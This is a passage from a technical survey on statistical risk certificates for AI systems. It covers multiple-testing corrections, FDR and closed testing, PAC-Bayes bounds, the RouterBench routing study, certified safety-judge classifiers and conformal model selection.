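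Other graphs suit a developer who has an order in mind but does not fully trust it. Suppose each of the five candidates starts with a limit of 0.02 and, if it passes, its whole limit is added to the next candidate's. In the order A to E, the limits for the first four candidates are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, and all four pass, as they do under fixed-sequence testing. In the reverse order, E, D and C fail at 0.02, but B passes at 0.02 and A at 0.04, whereas fixed-sequence testing in that order would certify no candidates.

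### Several limits at once

Many systems must meet more than one limit. A routing policy might have to answer at least 60% of requests and be wrong on at most 30% of those it answers. The null hypothesis is then that the candidate breaks at least one limit, and Angelopoulos and colleagues test it with the largest of the p-values for the individual limits.

Using each candidate's largest p-value is valid without a further correction for the number of limits. A bad candidate breaks at least one limit. Its largest p-value can be at or below u only if the p-value for that limit is too, and this happens with probability at most u. In effect, a candidate must pass the test for every limit. The largest p-values then go into Bonferroni, Holm or any other FWER procedure as before.

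A predictor that must meet several limits often has several settings, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Angelopoulos and colleagues built an image classifier with one threshold for rejecting unfamiliar images and another for the size of the prediction set. It had to reject at most 5% of ordinary images, and its sets had to miss the right label on at most 1% of the images it accepted. With 1,001 values for each threshold, there were about a million candidates, so Bonferroni at δ = 0.1 would have required p-values of about one in ten million. They instead used a graphical procedure that started from the safest combinations and moved outwards. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it broke a limit about 10% of the time, the most that δ = 0.1 allows.

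Such a graph is hard to design when every setting affects every risk. *Pareto testing*, which Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses part of the data to find a promising order:

1. Split the calibration sample in two. On the first part, estimate every risk and every other quantity of interest, such as cost, for all candidates.
2. Discard each candidate that another one matches or beats on every measure and strictly beats on at least one. The rest form the estimated Pareto frontier, the set of best available trade-offs.
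3. Still using the first part, compute each remaining candidate's largest p-value, and sort the candidates from smallest to largest.
4. Run fixed-sequence testing in that order on the second part, again using the largest p-value for each candidate.

The developer orders the candidates using one part of the calibration sample and tests them on the rest, so the order can be treated as fixed in the final tests. This leaves fewer cases for testing, but the developer can test each candidate at the full δ. The method can work better or worse than Holm's procedure on the whole sample, depending on how many candidates there are and how well the first part of the sample can rank them.

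A candidate chosen by optimisation tends to break limits that were not tested. Farzaneh and Simeone tuned a wireless scheduler with delay limits of 10 and 12 milliseconds for two classes of users. When they tested only the first limit, the chosen setting broke the second in 83% of 100 runs, and when they tested only the second, it broke the first in 87%. Pareto testing controlled both delays.

### When nothing passes

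If no candidate passes, the certified set is empty and the theorem holds trivially. The safe course for the developer is then to use a fallback that needs no certificate, such as sending requests to a person.

The set of passing candidates can be empty even when some candidates meet the risk limit. Suppose the limit is 10% and a candidate's true risk is 5%. With 100 calibration cases, the candidate has a 62% chance of passing an exact binomial test at δ = 0.1 if it is tested alone, but only a 12% chance if it is one of 50 candidates tested with a Bonferroni correction. With 1,000 cases, both chances are above 99%.

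A developer who uses simultaneous bounds can raise the limit α until a candidate passes, because the bounds hold regardless of the limit. Holm's procedure and fixed-sequence testing do not allow this, since their guarantee covers only one limit set in advance. Collecting more cases and running the same test again also gives bad candidates another chance to pass, so it requires methods designed for repeated testing.

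The level δ limits how often a developer certifies a bad candidate across all runs, including runs that return an empty set. It does not limit the share of bad systems among those in use. Suppose 100 developers run the procedure at δ = 0.1, and 90 have only bad candidates while ten have only good ones. On average, up to nine of the 90 will certify a bad candidate. If nine do, and the other ten developers all certify a good one, nearly half of the 19 systems in use exceed their risk limit, even though every developer followed a valid procedure.

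If the chooser always takes the candidate with the lowest measured risk, testing adds only the possibility of refusing to certify it. That candidate also has the smallest p-value, so it passes under a Bonferroni correction whenever any candidate does. Farzaneh and Simeone report an image-classification example in which the lowest-risk rule exceeded a 20% limit in 53% of runs and Learn then Test did so in 3%. Both rules, as they describe them, pick the lowest measured risk, so refusals would have to explain the entire difference. But in the one run they print, with 10,000 cases, the chosen candidate passed with a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, which suggests that refusals should almost never occur. The reported gap is therefore hard to reconcile with the procedure.

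A model that may decline to answer gives the developer another way to meet the limit, at a cost that is easy to calculate. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, considers a model whose risk is μ when it answers everything, with μ above α. Suppose it answers a share s of the cases with risk at most α. The loss on the remaining cases is at most 1, so μ ≤ αs + (1 − s). Rearranging gives the smallest share that the model must decline:

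1 − s ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

One large language model in Kotte's experiments had a risk of 24% when it extracted names from news text. To meet a 10% limit it would have to decline at least 15.6% of cases, even with a perfect confidence score and unlimited data. A smaller model with a risk of 42% would have to decline at least 35.6%.

Kotte then ran fixed-sequence tests over confidence thresholds for 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and risk limit. At limits below 20%, Hoeffding's bound certified 51 of them. A bound that uses the measured variance certified 72, and one that treats each case as a bet against the null hypothesis certified 80.

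The starting point may have contributed to the low totals. The scan begins at the strictest threshold that leaves at least 20 answered cases. If exactly 20 remain and the model answers them all correctly, Hoeffding's bound in Kotte's version is still 27%, so a scan with a 10% limit stops immediately. It would need 150 error-free answers to get past the first step. The most cautious candidate can also have the least evidence, so it is not always the best one to test first.

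### The RouterBench deployment study

Testing changes the choice more when the chooser wants something that conflicts with low risk, such as low cost. *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* (Hu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation with RouterBench, a collection of recorded answers and costs from many language models. Each candidate was a complete routing policy, which sends each request to a model or declines it.

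The contract capped the risk on answered requests at 30%, 50% or 70% and required at least 40% or 60% of requests to be answered. The risk is therefore averaged over a group of requests that depends on the policy, which complicates certificates for routers.

The study covered 19 task families, 12 of them subject areas of the MMLU exam benchmark. In each of 20 random splits, the researchers used 20% of the data to construct the policies, 20% to audit them and 60% to test the policy each rule chose. Combined with six contracts, two ways of scoring answers and two definitions of cost, this gave 9,120 decisions per rule. A deployment failed if the policy broke either limit on the test data.

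| Rule for choosing a policy | Deployed | Failed, among deployments | Deployed and failed, among all decisions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest that met the audit limits | 91.82% | 32.22% | 29.63% | none |
| Separate point check | 63.00% | 21.08% | 12.38% | none |
| Fixed margin of 10 points | 86.32% | 1.78% | 1.43% | none |
| MARC-P | 85.79% | 0.73% | 0.63% | none |
| MARC-S, margin of 2 points | 71.93% | 0.21% | 0.13% | approximate, for large samples |
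| Pareto testing | 84.41% | 0.60% | 0.49% | finite-sample |
| Learn then Test with Holm | 78.38% | 0.12% | 0.09% | finite-sample |

The cheapest policy that met the audit limits broke its contract in almost a third of deployments, by an average of 3.15 percentage points. It answered too few requests more often than it made too many errors. One would expect this when searching for a low price among policies close to the limits, because luck in the audit determines which ones qualify.

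For the separate point check, Hu and colleagues chose the policy on other data and then deployed it only if its measured results on the audit data met the contract. This removes selection bias from the audit but does not account for sampling error. A policy whose true risk is exactly at the limit passes such a check about half the time. The failure rate was 21.08%, so the final check needs a confidence bound or a p-value as well as fresh data.

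#### Which methods have a guarantee

Both Learn then Test with Holm's procedure and Pareto testing compute a Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value for each of the two limits and test each policy using the larger one. At δ = 0.1, the probability of certifying any policy that breaks either limit is at most 10% for every sample size, if the audit cases are independent and come from the same population as future requests.

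Learn then Test has the same guarantee with Bonferroni as with Holm, and its deployment and failure rates were also the same. Exact binomial tests also have this guarantee, but only where answers are either right or wrong. On that part of the data, using them with Holm raised the deployment rate from 75.26% to 77.72% without any additional failures.

MARC-S, one of two methods that Hu and colleagues propose, uses resampling with shared draws to bound every policy's margin simultaneously. Because it relies on resampling, its guarantee is only approximate. It also assumes that no policy is equally close to both of its limits.

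The remaining rules have no guarantee that still holds after a policy is chosen from the candidates. MARC-P, the other proposed method, computes a separate resampling bound for each policy and adds a buffer of five percentage points. Its bounds are pointwise, and Hu and colleagues describe its low failure rate as an empirical observation rather than a guarantee. A fixed margin has even less justification, because it stays the same however few cases there are. With a ten-point margin, a policy was deployed and failed in 4.01% of decisions when the audit sample was 10% of the data, and in 0.44% when it was 40%. A developer who saw only the larger audit would greatly overestimate how safe the margin is on a small one.

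MARC-P also did less well in a second experiment, which used 48 policies that learned to route requests by their text. It failed in 31 of 828 deployments (3.7%), compared with six of 699 for Pareto testing and two of 616 for Learn then Test with Holm. On the task of solving problems from the AIME mathematics competition, MARC-P failed in 14 of 104 deployments, while Holm's procedure allowed only 22 deployments, none of which failed. The decisions within a task reuse the same questions, so these counts are weaker evidence than their size suggests.

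#### What the low failure rates cost

Learn then Test deployed a policy 13 percentage points less often than the cheapest-policy rule. When the aim was to minimise average cost, the policies it chose cost about three times as much per request, although the two averages cover different sets of deployments. It deployed the apparent winner in under 9% of decisions and a different policy in about 70%.

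The guarantee allowed a bad certification in up to 10% of decisions, but Learn then Test deployed a policy that failed in only 0.09%. The gap is partly due to conservative p-values and Holm's procedure, and partly due to how the study chose among certified policies. Its rule considered those that cost at most 25% more than the cheapest certified policy and took the one with the largest measured margin. An adversary would take the policy closest to breaking its contract, or one that already breaks it. The theorem still limits the adversary's chance of finding a bad policy to 10%, but the measured rate of 0.12% applies only to a chooser who was trying to be safe.

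## Guarantees that hold on average over the candidates

With hundreds of candidates, controlling the FWER can leave very few in the certified set. A developer who plans to spread requests over many certified candidates, or to pick one at random, might accept a few bad ones in exchange for a larger set. The guarantees for such cases hold on average over the candidates, and they can fail badly when the developer does not choose at random.

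### The false discovery rate

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of bad candidates in the certified set, where an empty set counts as a share of zero. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it at or below a limit q:

1. Sort the K p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/K.
3. Certify the k candidates with the smallest p-values.

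The five confidence thresholds from the previous section have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.022, 0.060 and 0.300. At q = 0.1 the corresponding limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so four candidates pass. At δ = 0.1, Bonferroni certified two candidates and Holm's procedure certified three.

The difference grows with K. With 50 candidates, the 25th smallest p-value has to be at most 0.05 under Benjamini–Hochberg and at most 0.0038 under Holm. A rough calculation shows why the looser limit is enough. On average, at most Kt bad candidates have p-values of t or less. If k candidates pass at t = kq/K, at most about kq of them should be bad, which is a fraction q of those that pass. The calculation is rough because k depends on the same p-values.

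The exact proof requires the bad candidates' p-values to be independent of each other and of the other candidates' p-values, or to have a particular kind of positive dependence, as *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains. The p-values of candidates that share a calibration sample often rise and fall together, but this alone does not prove that they have the required kind of dependence.

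The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction is valid under any dependence between the p-values. It divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is 2.28 for five candidates and 4.5 for 50. In the example, it certifies three thresholds, the same as Holm. With 50 candidates, its limit for the smallest p-value is 4.5 times stricter than Bonferroni's, so it can certify fewer candidates than an FWER procedure when only a few are good.

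### The same procedure with e-values

An *e-value* is a non-negative number, computed from the sample, whose mean is at most 1 if the candidate is bad. Large values are evidence that the candidate is good. One way to compute it is to start with 1 and, for each case, multiply by 1 + μ(α − loss), where μ is a fixed stake between 0 and 1/(1 − α). If the risk is above α, each factor averages less than 1. For five errors in 100 cases, with α = 0.1 and μ = 0.56, the e-value is 5.3.

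Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced a version of Benjamini–Hochberg called e-BH. It finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least K/(kq), and certifies the k candidates with the largest e-values. This controls the FDR under any dependence without a correction. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) outlines the short proof:

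- If the procedure certifies k candidates, each has an e-value e of at least K/(kq), so 1/k ≤ qe/K.
- Each bad candidate in the set adds 1/k to the bad share. The bad share is therefore at most q/K times the sum of all the bad candidates' e-values.
- That sum has a mean of at most K, however the e-values are related, so the FDR is at most q.

However, e-values give weaker evidence than p-values from the same data. For five errors in 100, the reciprocal of the e-value, which is a valid p-value, is 0.19, while the exact binomial test gives 0.058. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that in practice e-BH's FDR is often far below the limit, which means it leaves out good candidates unnecessarily. E-BH can still find more good candidates than an FWER procedure that uses e-values. In a wireless-scheduling simulation with 20 candidate settings, Farzaneh and Simeone found a larger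 share of the reliable settings with e-BH than with a Bonferroni correction.

The proof also covers a chooser who wants only some of the candidates. The guarantee holds for any set of S candidates whose e-values are all at least K/(Sq). A single candidate therefore needs an e-value of at least K/q, which is the limit under the full Bonferroni correction.

### Two bad candidates among twenty

Suppose that on every calibration sample a procedure certifies 20 candidates, two of which are bad. The FDR is 10%, so the procedure meets a limit of q = 0.1, and a developer who picks one of the 20 at random gets a bad candidate 10% of the time. But the FWER is 100%, because every certified set contains a bad candidate, and an adversary who can recognise one will use it every time.

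The FDR also does not limit how high the risk of the bad candidates can be. If the 18 good candidates each have a risk of 10% and the two bad ones each have a risk of 60%, choosing at random gives an average risk of 15%, but the adversary can choose a candidate with a risk of 60%.

An ordinary developer can cause the same problem by accident. Farzaneh and Simeone test 100 prompt templates for classifying film reviews, with an error limit of 20% and an FDR limit of 10%, and then deploy the shortest certified prompt to save money. Their testing method lets the developer specify in advance which prompts are probably more reliable, and in their illustration these are the longer ones. If that is right, choosing the shortest prompt favours the candidates most likely to be bad. The 10% limit applies on average over the certified set, so the chance that the shortest prompt is bad could be much higher.

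### Bounding the bad share in every subset

The FDR is an average over calibration samples, so a developer cannot tell from it how many candidates in the certified set are bad. For example, a procedure with an FDR of 10% could certify 20 bad candidates and no good ones on a tenth of the samples, and only good candidates on the rest.

In 2011, Goeman and Solari showed how to bound the number of bad candidates in every possible subset at once, using *closed testing*. *On the error control of invariant causal prediction* (2024) describes the method in three steps, which here become:

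1. For every non-empty group of candidates, test at level δ the hypothesis that all its members are bad.
2. Rule out a group only if the test rejects this hypothesis for the group itself and for every larger group that contains it.
3. For any set S, let u(S) be the size of the largest group within S that step 2 did not rule out, or zero if there is none.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every set S contains at most u(S) bad candidates. The proof depends only on the test for B, the group of all bad candidates. This test wrongly rejects with probability at most δ. When it does not reject, step 2 cannot rule out B or any group within B. The bad members of S form such a group, so u(S) is at least their number.

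In the example with five thresholds, suppose the test for a group of g candidates rejects when the group's smallest p-value is at most 0.1/g. The largest group not rejected is D and E, whose smallest p-value (0.060, for D) is above 0.1/2 = 0.05. With 90% confidence, the number of bad candidates is then zero among A, B and C, at most one among A to D, and at most two among all five. Benjamini–Hochberg certified A to D with an expected bad share of at most 10%, if its dependence condition holds. Closed testing shows, with 90% confidence, that only D could be bad among those four.

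As *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2016) points out, an analyst can look at the data, choose any set and revise the choice as often as they like. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the set. But an adversary who may use any one of A to D will use D if it is bad. Only a set with a bound of zero prevents this, and with this test the largest such set is the one that Holm's procedure certifies.

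A bound above zero on the number of bad candidates is useful to a developer who divides requests equally among the candidates. If at most two of 20 are bad, at most 10% of requests go to bad candidates, and this holds for the set in use rather than on average over samples. An adversary who controls the routing, however, can send every request to the bad ones.

Five candidates form 31 groups, and 50 form more than 10¹⁵. For some tests, including the one in the example, sorting the p-values is enough to find the bounds. *Simultaneous high-probability bounds on the false discovery proportion* (2018) notes that for other tests there may be no fast method. Switching to a different kind of method offers no statistical advantage, because any method for bounding these shares that is not a form of closed testing can be improved, as Goeman, Hemerik and Solari proved in *Only Closed Testing Procedures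 are Admissible for Controlling False Discovery Proportions* (2019).

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds limit the average risk of a candidate drawn at random, without classifying candidates as good or bad. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Let Q be a distribution that gives candidate j the probability Q(j). Its risk R(Q) is the sum of Q(j)Rⱼ over all candidates, and R̂(Q) is the same average of the empirical risks. The developer also fixes another distribution P, the *prior*, before seeing the calibration sample. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far Q is from P:

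KL(Q‖P) = Σⱼ Q(j) ln( Q(j)/P(j) )

It is zero when Q equals P, and grows as Q concentrates on candidates to which P gives little weight. A standard bound, due to McAllester, holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all Q at once:

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ)) / (2n) )

Because the bound holds for all Q on the same samples, the chooser can pick Q after seeing the calibration results, or even while knowing the true risks. Only P has to be fixed in advance. If Q puts all its weight on a single candidate k, then Q(k) = 1 and the divergence is ln(1/P(k)). For a uniform prior over K candidates, this is ln K, the same term that the union bound adds.

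| Q, for a million candidates and a uniform prior | KL(Q‖P) | Margin (n = 1,000, δ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on all candidates | 0 | 0.055 |
| Equal weight on 1,000 of them | 6.9 | 0.081 |
| All weight on one candidate | 13.8 | 0.100 |

The union bound's margin for a million candidates is 0.090, slightly below the last row, because it does not need the term 2 + √(2n). For a finite candidate set, we can remove that term whenever the chooser uses a single candidate. Give candidate k the share P(k)δ of the failure probability. The shares add up to δ, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

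Rₖ ≤ R̂ₖ + √( (ln(1/P(k)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ) for every k

With a uniform prior, this is the union bound. A developer who expects a particular one of 50 candidates to win can instead give it half the prior weight and divide the rest equally among the others. With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.1, the favourite's margin falls from 0.056 to 0.039, and the others' margins rise only to 0.059.

The prior matters most when the candidate set is very large. If the candidates are all sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, ln K is 230 and the margin with 1,000 cases is 0.34. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) warns that, with small samples, uninformative priors can make bounds for prompts useless. A prior that favours plausible text would give a sensible prompt a smaller margin.

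### Certificates for AI safety judges

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) used a prior of this kind to certify language models that classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. They fine-tuned five published models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on labelled cases. The prior gives each fine-tuned model a weight of roughly 2 to the power −b, where b is the number of bits needed to describe how it differs from the published model, so each bit adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the divergence.

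Short descriptions require very small changes to the model. In the most compact version for one 8-billion-parameter model, the adjusted weights and their common scale take 80 bits. The table shows test error rates and 95% confidence upper bounds for the most compact type of judge, as ranges over the five models.

| Dataset | Cases used | Test error | Certified upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
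| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, produced changes that took 0.8 million to 28 million bits to describe on BeaverTails, and its bound was 100% on every dataset. But its judges had test error rates on BeaverTails 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower than those of the compact judges, so a developer who chooses a compact judge to get a useful certificate gives up some accuracy.

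The developer can train, choose and certify a judge on the same cases, because the bound covers every judge that the code can describe. Recording which of 1,000 training configurations was chosen adds at most ten bits to the judge's description. For a single judge, held-out data can be more efficient. On the two smallest datasets, Lamb and colleagues got a tighter bound by reserving about 10% of the cases for a separate test. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) also describes PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as much weaker than estimates from held-out data.

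### A certificate for one fixed distribution

A developer might certify only the distribution over predictors that the system is meant to use. Suppose a router sends each request to one of 50 models chosen uniformly at random. The average loss of the 50 models on a case is itself a loss between 0 and 1, so the bound for one fixed predictor applies. With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.034 instead of 0.056.

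This certificate gives much less protection if an adversary changes the probabilities. Let Q′ be the adversary's distribution, and suppose that Q′(j) is at most c times Q(j) for every candidate. Since losses cannot be negative,

R(Q′) = Σⱼ Q′(j)Rⱼ ≤ c · Σⱼ Q(j)Rⱼ = c · R(Q)

An adversary who can at most double each model's probability (c = 2) can at most double the risk. Stable selection rules, whose probabilities change little when the data change slightly, limit c in a similar way. But an adversary who can send every request to one model has c = 50, and the risk can reach the bound. If one model errs on half of all cases and the other 49 never err, the average risk is 1%, and the adversary can raise it to 50%. An adversary who controls a tenth of the requests can raise it to 5.9%. If Q gives some model zero probability and the adversary can use that model, no finite c exists and the certificate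 gives no protection.

With simultaneous bounds, the developer would have seen that one model had a high measured risk and could have removed it. Those bounds add 2.2 percentage points to the margin in this example, whereas the certificate for Q has to be multiplied by 50.

The same argument applies to FDR control. Picking at random from a certified set of at most m candidates gives a bad one with probability at most q, so an adversary finds a bad one with probability at most mq. For 20 candidates and q = 0.1, the bound is 200%, which is vacuous. Limiting the adversary's probability to 10% would require an FDR limit of 0.5%.

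Unlike simultaneous bounds, the factor c also covers an adversary who sees each input before choosing a model. If the adversary's probabilities are at most c times Q's on every input, the inequality holds for the loss on each case, and therefore for the average, as long as the inputs come from the same population. For 50 models that each err on 1% of cases, the adversary's error rate is at most 50%, and an adversary can reach this limit if no two models err on the same case.

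## Choosing a model for conformal prediction on the calibration data

Conformal prediction gives a poor model the same coverage as a good one, but with wider prediction sets. A developer with K trained models and one calibration sample will therefore want the model with the narrowest sets, usually judged by average size. With the distance score |y − f(x)|, all of a model's intervals have width 2q̂, so the model with the lowest cutoff q̂ has the narrowest intervals.

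Choosing the model with the lowest cutoff introduces selection bias, because a low cutoff is partly a matter of luck. Suppose 50 models have the same distribution of scores and make independent errors, and the developer calibrates them all on the same 99 cases with α = 0.1. Their cutoffs then differ only by luck, and the model with the lowest cutoff also has the lowest coverage. A model fixed in advance covers 90% of future cases on average, but the one with the lowest cutoff covers only about 82%.

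The loss is usually smaller in practice. If one model is clearly the most accurate, it is selected on nearly every calibration sample, so the choice depends little on chance. If the models make similar errors, their cutoffs are too low on the same samples, so choosing among them has little effect.

### Selecting without a correction

Yang and Kuchibhotla (2021), in *Finite-sample Efficient Conformal Prediction*, study two ways to select the narrowest model. The first computes the usual cutoff for every model, keeps the model with the narrowest sets and makes no correction. A union bound over 50 models that each miss 10% of cases gives no guarantee at all, because 50 × 10% is more than 100%. Yang and Kuchibhotla prove a much better bound. If the cases are independent, the selected model's average coverage is at least

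(1 + 1/n)(1 − α) − ( √(ln(2K)/2) + 1/3 ) / √n

Choosing among K models on the calibration data lowers the guaranteed coverage by an amount of order √(log K / n), where n is the number of calibration cases. For 50 models, 1,000 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the guaranteed coverage is 0.9009 − 0.0585, or 84.2%.

The proof compares each model's coverage on the calibration sample with its true coverage. Each model's cutoff is chosen to cover at least a share (1 + 1/n)(1 − α) of the calibration cases. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the gap between calibration coverage and true coverage for all cutoffs at once, so the developer may compute the cutoff from the same data. A union bound extends this limit to all K models. The selected model's gap cannot exceed the largest gap among the K models, and the second term of the formula bounds the average size of that largest gap.

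The bound can be pessimistic because it allows for the worst case. With 1,000 calibration cases, the narrowest of the 50 equally good models would cover about 88% of future cases on average.

Yang and Kuchibhotla's own experiments show an even smaller loss. They selected among 1,200 candidates based on random forests and found coverage close to 90% on six real datasets, though it fell to 85% in the worst simulated case. Each run on real data used 768 cases for training and calibration together, and the bound would have guaranteed only about 82% even if all of them had been used for calibration. Many of the candidates differed only in a tuning setting, which probably explains much of the difference between the guarantee and the observed coverage.

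To guarantee 90% coverage, the developer can build the sets with a smaller α. With 50 models and 1,000 cases, an α of 0.0415 is enough. This doesn't work for small samples. With 100 cases and just two models, the possible loss of coverage exceeds ten percentage points, so the adjusted sets have to contain every possible answer.

### Splitting the calibration sample

Yang and Kuchibhotla's second method selects the model on one part of the calibration sample and computes the final cutoff on the other. Because the model is fixed before the final calibration, the usual rank argument gives coverage of at least 1 − α, assuming only that the cases are exchangeable.

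Splitting also allows any selection rule that does not use the second part. The developer could choose the cheapest model, or an adversary who knows how every model performs could choose the worst one, and average coverage would still be at least 90%. *Decoupled Conformal Optimisation* (2026) uses the same separation to choose the score function and other settings as well as the model.

Splitting the calibration data leaves fewer cases for both selection and calibration. If a developer halves a sample of 1,000, the standard deviation of the final coverage rises from about 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points. The selection is also noisier, so the developer is more likely to pick a model with unnecessarily wide sets. On Yang and Kuchibhotla's real datasets, selecting without a split gave sets 7% to 18% narrower, with coverage still close to 90%.

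### Including the new case in the selection

Uncorrected selection loses coverage because it uses the calibration cases but not the new case. Liang and colleagues restore the symmetry by adding the new case to the selection. Its true answer is unknown, so their method tries every possible answer y for the new input x:

1. Add the hypothetical case (x, y) to the n calibration cases.
2. For each model, take as its cutoff the k-th smallest of the n + 1 scores, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.
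3. Select the model with the narrowest sets at these cutoffs.
4. Include y in the prediction set if its score under the selected model is at or below that model's cutoff.

The guarantee depends only on what happens when y is the true answer. All n + 1 cases are then exchangeable, and the selection ignores their order, so it picks the same model whichever case is the new one. The usual rank argument therefore applies to that model's scores and gives coverage of at least 1 − α.

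When the answer y is a number, we can rule out models without running a selection for each of its infinitely many possible values. Adding one score to the n calibration scores keeps each model's cutoff between their (k − 1)-th and k-th smallest values. A model can therefore be selected for some y only if its sets at the lower value are no wider than the ordinary winner's sets at the usual cutoff.

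With the distance score, the developer can form the interval f(x) ± q̂ for each model f that meets this condition and combine the intervals. Here q̂ is the ordinary winner's cutoff. The table gives an invented example with 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, so k = 90.

| Model | 89th smallest score | 90th smallest score | Can be selected | Prediction for x | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 5.0 | yes | 20 | 15 to 25 |
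| B | 4.9 | 5.2 | yes | 21 | 16 to 26 |
| C | 5.3 | 5.6 | no | 23 | none |

Uncorrected selection would use model A and return the interval from 15 to 25. The new method returns 15 to 26, because it could select B if the true answer were between 25 and 26. The correction is small here because A and B make similar predictions. If their predictions were far apart, the prediction set could consist of two separate intervals.

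Liang and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with 300 features, where each model was a linear regression on a random tenth of the features. They ran 5,000 trials per setting. With 100 calibration cases, uncorrected selection lost more coverage as the number of models grew, while the new method kept the intended 90%. Its prediction sets also tended to be narrower than those from splitting, and were often about as narrow as those of the best single model.

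The next experiment used a dataset of protein structures, with 400 models and 500 calibration cases. The results are averages over 100 random draws of the data, each with 100 test cases.

| Method | Coverage | Average interval length |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected selection | 88.10% | 13.56 |
| Uncorrected selection with a smaller α | 99.17% | 19.76 |
| Splitting the sample | 90.16% | 14.44 |
| Including the new case | 89.91% | 14.18 |
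| Best single model | not reported | 14.01 |

Each coverage figure has a sampling error of roughly 0.3 percentage points, so the shortfall for uncorrected selection is real, while 89.91% is consistent with the guarantee. Yang and Kuchibhotla's bound guarantees only 80.5% coverage here, which is why adjusting α to compensate made the intervals so wide. The new method's intervals were only 2% shorter than those from splitting, so a developer with 500 or more cases may reasonably prefer splitting, which is simpler.

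The same approach works for other selection rules. In *Optimal Model Selection for Conformalized Robust Optimization*, Bao, Hu and colleagues (2025) select the model whose prediction sets lead to the best decisions, for example in medical diagnosis. Without a correction, they get the same coverage bound as Yang and Kuchibhotla. When they include the hypothetical case in the selection, they recover the full 1 − α guarantee.

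### Other losses and several settings at once

In its original form, conformal risk control chooses one setting θ and requires that the loss never rise as θ increases. The rule takes the smallest θ at which the sum of the calibration losses plus 1, divided by n + 1, is at most α. The added 1 is the largest possible loss on the new case.

Many useful losses do not behave this way. If a classifier answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, raising the threshold can remove correct answers and increase the error rate among those that remain. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, replaces the ordering requirement with *stability*, which measures how much the selection depends on any single case. The definition compares two averages over the n calibration cases and the new case, using their true answers:

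- Leave out each case in turn, choose θ from the other n cases, and record the loss on the case left out.
- Choose θ once from all n + 1 cases with a reference algorithm, and record the loss on every case.

The selection algorithm is β-stable if, on average over samples, the first figure exceeds the second by at most β. If the reference algorithm has an expected loss of at most α − β, the selection algorithm's expected loss on a new case is at most α.

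By exchangeability, the new case is like any other left-out case, so the first average has the same expected value as the loss the developer will see. The second average has an expected value of at most α − β, and the difference between them is at most β, so the developer's expected loss is at most α.

For losses that never increase with θ, the original rule has β = 0, which gives the original guarantee. The proof also holds when θ is a list of settings or a choice of model, as long as the algorithm's output doesn't depend on the order of the cases.

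Finding β is difficult. Angelopoulos proves a general bound for choosing from a grid of settings, provided that one of them always has zero loss. With 101 settings and 1,000 independent cases, the expected loss can exceed the limit by up to 7.5 percentage points, which is too much for most uses. In his experiments, he estimates β by resampling. He repeatedly draws n + 1 cases from the calibration sample with replacement, calculates the difference between the two averages for each draw, and takes the mean of these differences.

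The estimates of β were small. For an image classifier that could decline to answer, β was 0.006 with 1,000 calibration cases. Without a correction, the classifier's accuracy on the images it answered was just below the 90% target, and subtracting β from the limit brought it slightly above. For the share of false pixels in images of gut polyps, β was about 0.00007 with 500 cases. β was 0.0018 in an experiment with five settings, in which Angelopoulos adjusted predictions of reoffending to be right on average for each of three racial groups and both sexes.

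These estimates have no proven guarantee, because Angelopoulos has not shown that resampling always gives a large enough β. The estimated β could be too small when the error rate stays close to the limit over a wide range of thresholds. Removing one case can then move the chosen threshold a long way, and the resampled data may not reflect how often this happens.

### If an adversary replaces the selection rule

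Including the new case in model selection preserves the coverage guarantee when the developer follows a selection rule specified in advance. It does not protect against an adversary who ignores the rule, looks at the calibration sample and uses the ordinary prediction sets of a different model. Each model's sets cover 90% of cases on average over calibration samples, but the adversary can pick a model whose cutoff is too low on this particular sample. With 50 equally good models, independent errors and 99 calibration cases, average coverage again falls to about 82%.

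A developer might try two rules for choosing a model, one that compares average set width and one that compares median set width, then keep whichever rule gives the narrower sets. Each rule has a guarantee when used alone, but neither guarantee covers choosing between the rules after seeing their results.

The stability guarantee has the same limit, because β applies to only one selection algorithm. An adversary who knows the true risks can pick a setting with a high risk, however stable the developer's algorithm was. A set certified by Learn then Test protects against this. In Angelopoulos's experiments, Learn then Test was more conservative, as expected, because its guarantee must hold on most calibration samples rather than on average.

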